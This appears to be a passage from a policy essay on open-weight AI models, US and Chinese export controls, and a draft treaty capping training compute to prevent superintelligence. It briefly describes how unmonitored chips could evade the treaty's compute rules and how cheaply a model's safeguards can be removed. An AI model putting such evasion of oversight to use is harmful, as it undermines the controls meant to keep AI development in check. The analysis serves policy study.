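The main reason to think that promoting open-weight models conflicts with limiting superintelligence is that a government that wrongly holds back a model can allow its release later, but it can't undo a release it wrongly allowed. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how Anthropic disabled two closed models worldwide in June 2026 after the Commerce Department required a licence for foreigners to use them. DeepSeek could not have disabled R1 worldwide, because other people had already downloaded its weights.

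Published weights also give other developers a head start, since the original developer has already done most of the computing. If an agreement counted only the new computing, someone could improve a published model while staying below the threshold, even if training the same model from scratch would have exceeded it. How much stronger the improved model would be is uncertain, since OpenAI saw large gains in biology but tiny ones in hacking.

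Neither argument shows that governments must stop releasing weaker models to cap the strongest. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose a version of tiered governance in which developers publish a model only when credible evidence shows that they can manage its risks. This is compatible with a joint limit as long as models in the lower tiers remain safe after modification, which tests like OpenAI's can help establish. But the tiers would have to be the same in both countries. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can currently publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

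The cost of hardware also limits who can run powerful models, up to a point. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Forkast (2026). Even compressed to half a byte each, the weights would take up 1,400 gigabytes, more than the 1,280 gigabytes of memory on sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals could run such a model at a useful speed. But R1 is about a quarter of Kimi K3's size and would fit on the same chips at one byte per weight. Developers also keep finding ways to make smaller models more capable, so expensive hardware is more likely to delay the spread of a capability than to prevent it.

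### Checking a rival's published weights

Openness could also make an agreement easier to verify. In June 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Loke and Casper argued that open-weight models were an unusually promising subject for cooperation. Researchers anywhere can download a model and check whether it meets a standard, without trusting its developer. They proposed a working group of American and Chinese experts, which could lead to shared standards for high-risk open-weight models and eventually to red lines for closed models.

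CAISI ran the published DeepSeek V4 model on rented chips and found an eight-month lag, while DeepSeek's own figures had implied two months. Governments can also test models quickly. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, although the Commerce Department then held back the results for months.

But inspectors can't learn anything about unreleased models by checking published weights. A government could let its rival inspect every model it had published while secretly training a far stronger one. The United States would also learn more about Chinese AI than China would about American AI, because the most capable models are closed, as AISI has consistently found, and the strongest closed models are American.

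Another difficulty is that full independent testing can begin only after a model's weights are released, which is too late to prevent the release. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights came out, but they had to use a hosted version, on which they could run only some of their tests. Loke and Casper's plan could therefore build shared standards and working relationships, but it could not verify a ban on superintelligence.

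### How one draft treaty treats published weights

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so they limit computing instead. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform.

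Scher and colleagues' draft would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would face no oversight. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP and published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using these published models, but they try to prevent substantial improvements to them. Because published weights provide a head start, the draft would ban further training of any existing model above 10²³ FLOP, a lower threshold than the one for new runs.

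Enforcement depends on finding the chips. The draft would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes secretly training a large new model impractical. But at that speed, someone with 16 unmonitored H100s, worth half a million dollars, could reach 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days and break the rule on existing models. Removing a model's safeguards usually takes far less computing than that, so the draft would do little to prevent it.

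The draft would also restrict open-weight AI much more than a cap on only the strongest models would. DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI trained gpt-oss with about 5 × 10²⁴, so both would have been illegal without a special exemption. Scher and colleagues set the threshold this low because the computing needed for a given capability falls by about two-thirds each year. For the same reason, they would ban conducting or publishing research that makes training general-purpose AI much more efficient. The US and China could keep promoting existing open-weight models and small new ones, but would have to give up much of what they set out to promote in 2025.

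Scher and colleagues also want the two countries to start work now on standards for open-weight models that could help people make biological and other weapons, much as Loke and Casper suggest. But the full treaty depends on a judgement from August 2025 that running existing models could not do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. If running a published model could do so, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, and they could not reach the private copies. The August 2025 judgement needs testing again because by December 2026 the best open-weight model on Raschka's list was only 93 days behind the closed frontier.

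## What Washington and Beijing have done since

Since the 2025 plans, both governments have moved to control the models themselves. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to two closed American models for less than four weeks. In October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on the largest Chinese models, including open-weight ones.

### Beijing's talks with its AI companies

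In June 2026, Chinese officials began discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models, both open and closed, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. Reuters made the talks public on 7 July. The commerce ministry led the talks and called in Alibaba, Z.ai and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that the options went as far as barring public release, and some concerned models that the companies had not yet released. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the Washington research group FDD, links the talks to worry about how Chinese models could help hackers, the same worry that had prompted the American order in June.

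On 17 July Xi Jinping urged the audience at the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open ...", and ended his speech with a call to "improve measures to guard against loss of control". Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 the day before the speech and published its weights on 27 July. Officials had spent weeks discussing whether to hold back such models, but they allowed its release.

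Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disputes some observers' view that the speech proved Beijing had chosen openness whatever the risk. Xi's wording on "open source and openness" is a standing formula from the 2017 AI plan, not a verdict on Kimi K3. The second of Xi's four views on AI, straight after openness, was about security and controllability. Webster adds that "control" in official Chinese means more than keeping a system from going rogue, though it certainly includes that. The speech is therefore some evidence that Xi takes the danger seriously, but poor evidence that he would accept a limit on superintelligence.

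Webster reasons that Beijing could have stopped DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and so must have found their risks acceptable. Webster doubts that dissidents using open models would change that judgment, because identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to reach a large Chinese audience unnoticed. Webster thinks a model that threatened Chinese computer networks would be more likely to change it. In mid-August 2026, Webster thought Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness against control.

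Cheung and Wang (2026) see a clearer direction in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, published the same week. Their main evidence is a proposal that Chen Bing of Nankai University made in May at a roundtable of China's Supreme People's Court. Under Chen's scheme, developers would register basic open models with a regulator, while frontier models would face export controls and a security assessment. Developers would in principle withhold core technology that bears on national security, or release it only within strict limits. Another scholar, Huang Li, would instead base restrictions on a model's danger, and bar developers from publishing any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems.

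Cheung and Wang also explain why Beijing would want tiers and not a general ban. Chinese ministries, banks and military units can run a model offline, on secret data, only if they hold the weights. Keeping the most sensitive models inside China would preserve that benefit. An engineer at Z.ai told them that publishing the largest models changes little, because few people have the computers to run them, and the United States, which has the computers, already has better models. That is a reasonable answer to the fear of a foreign rival, but not to the fear of losing control of a system, which doesn't depend on who has the better model.

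A professor's proposal is weak evidence of what a government will do, and Cheung and Wang acknowledge that tiers were not yet in legislation. Their view is more compatible with Webster's than the headlines suggest, since Webster describes what Beijing had decided and they describe where the discussion was going. Two months later, the commerce ministry provided evidence for both views.

### What the October draft would control

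On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence (Ministry of Commerce, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest solar power and biomedicine. The draft was open for comment until 15 November. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which goes through the annex item by item, found no amended or final version on the commerce ministry's website on 28 October. The terms described here come from the draft and could change in the final catalogue.

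A large model would go on the restricted list, which means that its export needs a licence, if it met any one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion weights;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The ranking condition depends on how a model compares with others, so a small model that ranks highly enough would need a licence too. The restricted list also includes advanced agents, some AI chip designs, the use of AI to find software flaws, and models trained on what Chinese law calls "important data".

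The prohibited list is narrower. It includes models trained on "core data" (a legal category for the data that matter most to national security) and high-performance agents built mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. It also includes using AI to write and mutate malicious code.

For open-weight models, the treatment depends on how and when the model leaves China.

| What a Chinese company does | Treatment in the draft |
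|---|---|
| Sells foreigners access to a restricted model through an interface, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Leaves online weights that it has already published | Outside the controls |
| Publishes the weights of a new restricted model | Needs a licence, which can be automatic |
| Installs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Needs a licence, which can be automatic |
| Installs a restricted model on other computers abroad | Needs a licence |
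| Exports a model trained on core data | Prohibited |

The exemption for public technology covers only what is already public, not open-weight AI in general. Xie and Huang (2026), reporters for the state news agency Xinhua, write that a new release would count as an export, although the ministry promised that companies could go ahead almost as soon as they had reported it. Caixin (2026), a Chinese business magazine, also distinguishes past releases, which are exempt, from future ones, which can get automatic licences.

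Rong (2026), writing for the Chinese magazine South Reviews, applied the thresholds to current models. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion weights. The published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen are exempt because they are already public, but ERNIE 5.0 is not exempt because it is closed. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, whose weights are also public, is too small to meet the size condition at 1.6 trillion weights but ranks in the top ten by Rong's count. The ministry has not named any models, so this is Rong's reading. If it is right, the next flagship from Moonshot or DeepSeek would probably need a licence.

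One part of the draft took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the ministry before they export any technology on the list, including exports already under way. Registration is not a licence. In a commentary on 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian, an account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and then completed open releases. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange the next day that it had registered. So in its first week, the requirement did not stop open releases by at least two well-known companies.

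### What the draft does and does not limit

The ministry said the draft was partly meant to keep AI under human control. But export rules restrict only what leaves the country, not what anyone builds there. A Chinese company could train a model of any size, keep the weights in China and sell access to it worldwide. China's computing threshold is also a hundred times higher than the one in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, and a developer whose model crossed it would only have to apply for a licence to export it.

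The thresholds are also based on size and rank, which are only loosely related to danger. A model with 2 trillion weights would need a licence even if it were useless to a hacker. A smaller model outside the top ten might not need one, unless officials decided it fell under the separate entry for finding software flaws. Huang Li's list of dangerous abilities would be closer to what a safety limit requires, but officials would need reliable tests to apply it. Without them, The Wire China points out, some of their judgements may be wrong.

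Keeping valuable technology in Chinese hands was at least as strong a motive as safety. Rong traces the draft partly to Manus, a start-up that developed an AI agent in China and then moved its headquarters to Singapore. Manus agreed in December 2025 to be bought by Meta for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion, but China's planning agency blocked the sale in April 2026. The October rules require registration when control of a listed technology passes to a foreign owner, a requirement far better suited to sales like that of Manus than to an AI system escaping human control.

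Even so, the draft's licence requirement for publishing leading models would give Beijing a form of control it has lacked. Officials would know about releases in advance, and they could later replace automatic approval with a real review without designing a new system. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) similarly argues that Beijing is letting models keep flowing while making clear that it can stop them. Cheung and Wang were right about the form of the rules, because the draft sorts AI into prohibited, restricted and free. Webster's caution holds up better on the substance, since the ministry offered frontier open models automatic licences instead of the security assessment Chen Bing wanted.

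The draft also supplies some of the definitions and grades missing from China's 2025 texts, though these cover exports, not what models may do.

### Washington controlled closed models and left open ones alone

The American plan of 2025 let developers choose between open and closed release. Washington later intervened against Anthropic, which had chosen closed release. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a possible way around the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not tell its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. According to Lawfare, an online journal of national security law, this was the first American export control on an AI model rather than on the chips that train one. The government had lifted it by 9 July.

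Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June under a licence that permits nearly everything, and advertised it as a model that no border could cut off. Lawfare calls this the market's reply to the order. Z.ai must have had the model ready before then, so only the advertising can have been a reply, but it made a fair point to foreign customers.

The American order and the Chinese draft restrict nearly opposite things. Washington blocked foreigners from using closed models through an interface, which Beijing's draft leaves unrestricted. Beijing wants to require a licence to publish weights. Washington has no comparable rule, and Cheung and Wang argue that it has no legal tool for imposing one. The Biden administration's export framework of January 2025 would have required licences for the weights of advanced closed models, but it left published weights untouched, and the Trump administration rescinded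 it two days before it was to take effect. Chinese legal scholars have noticed this gap, and two of them describe open release as a channel that American regulators will find hard to block.

Another US order, issued in June 2026, set up voluntary testing of models before release. According to reports in August, it excluded open models. If the aim is to prevent irreversible harm, open models need testing more than closed ones. Government testers examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights, so American officials can examine an open model before release. But voluntary testing would not give them the power to block a release, even if it covered every model.

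Kimi K3 set off a debate in Washington about Chinese models. Proposals included bans by country of origin and labels showing where a model was made. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* argues for testing every model, whatever its origin, for risks from hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control, and barring those that fail from the American market. Either approach would affect adoption in the United States more than the spread of weights, which would remain available elsewhere. The testing proposal is more useful for anyone who wants a joint limit, because Beijing could conceivably apply the same tests but could hardly join a ban on Chinese models.

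American companies lobbied for openness. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter of July 2026 that Microsoft and Nvidia have both posted, argues that the country's leadership depends less on any single frontier model than on an open ecosystem that "diffuses into every sector". Both companies stand to gain from such wide adoption, since Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft rents out computers to people who run models. If the letter is right, a cap on the very strongest models would harm the United States less, though the companies may not have intended that implication.

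Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, replied to the letter. He has also proposed that democracies jointly control the AI supply chain and bring in other countries, a plan that Yuyuan Tantian presents as the opposite of China's approach. That contrast is slightly too favorable to Beijing, because Beijing reserved extra help with technology exports for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it founded in July with 28 other countries.

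### Three summits

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in September the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. They have also agreed on human involvement in military decisions, which AsiaOne describes more narrowly as human control over decisions about nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi had already endorsed that narrower commitment in November 2024.

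None of this limits how capable a model may become or whether a developer may publish its weights. The military commitment restricts one use of AI, but it binds the two governments, not their companies, and applies equally to weak and strong systems. The incident channel could matter in a crisis. If a closed American model were attacking Chinese networks, a call to Washington might get the developer to switch it off. If the model were open-weight, the same call could only warn the other side and help it prepare.

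The "minimum guardrails" for AI were announced but not agreed on. The announcement could start a negotiation, but neither government can hold the other to it.

China's commerce ministry said in October that it wanted to work with other countries on the risks of AI spreading and escaping control, the two risks a joint limit would have to address. But on 19 November, Bloomberg reported, Trump told foreign leaders that although AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, "we oppose any form of robust regulation". An inspected cap on training would be robust regulation on almost any reading, so Trump would have to make an exception for superintelligence to accept one.
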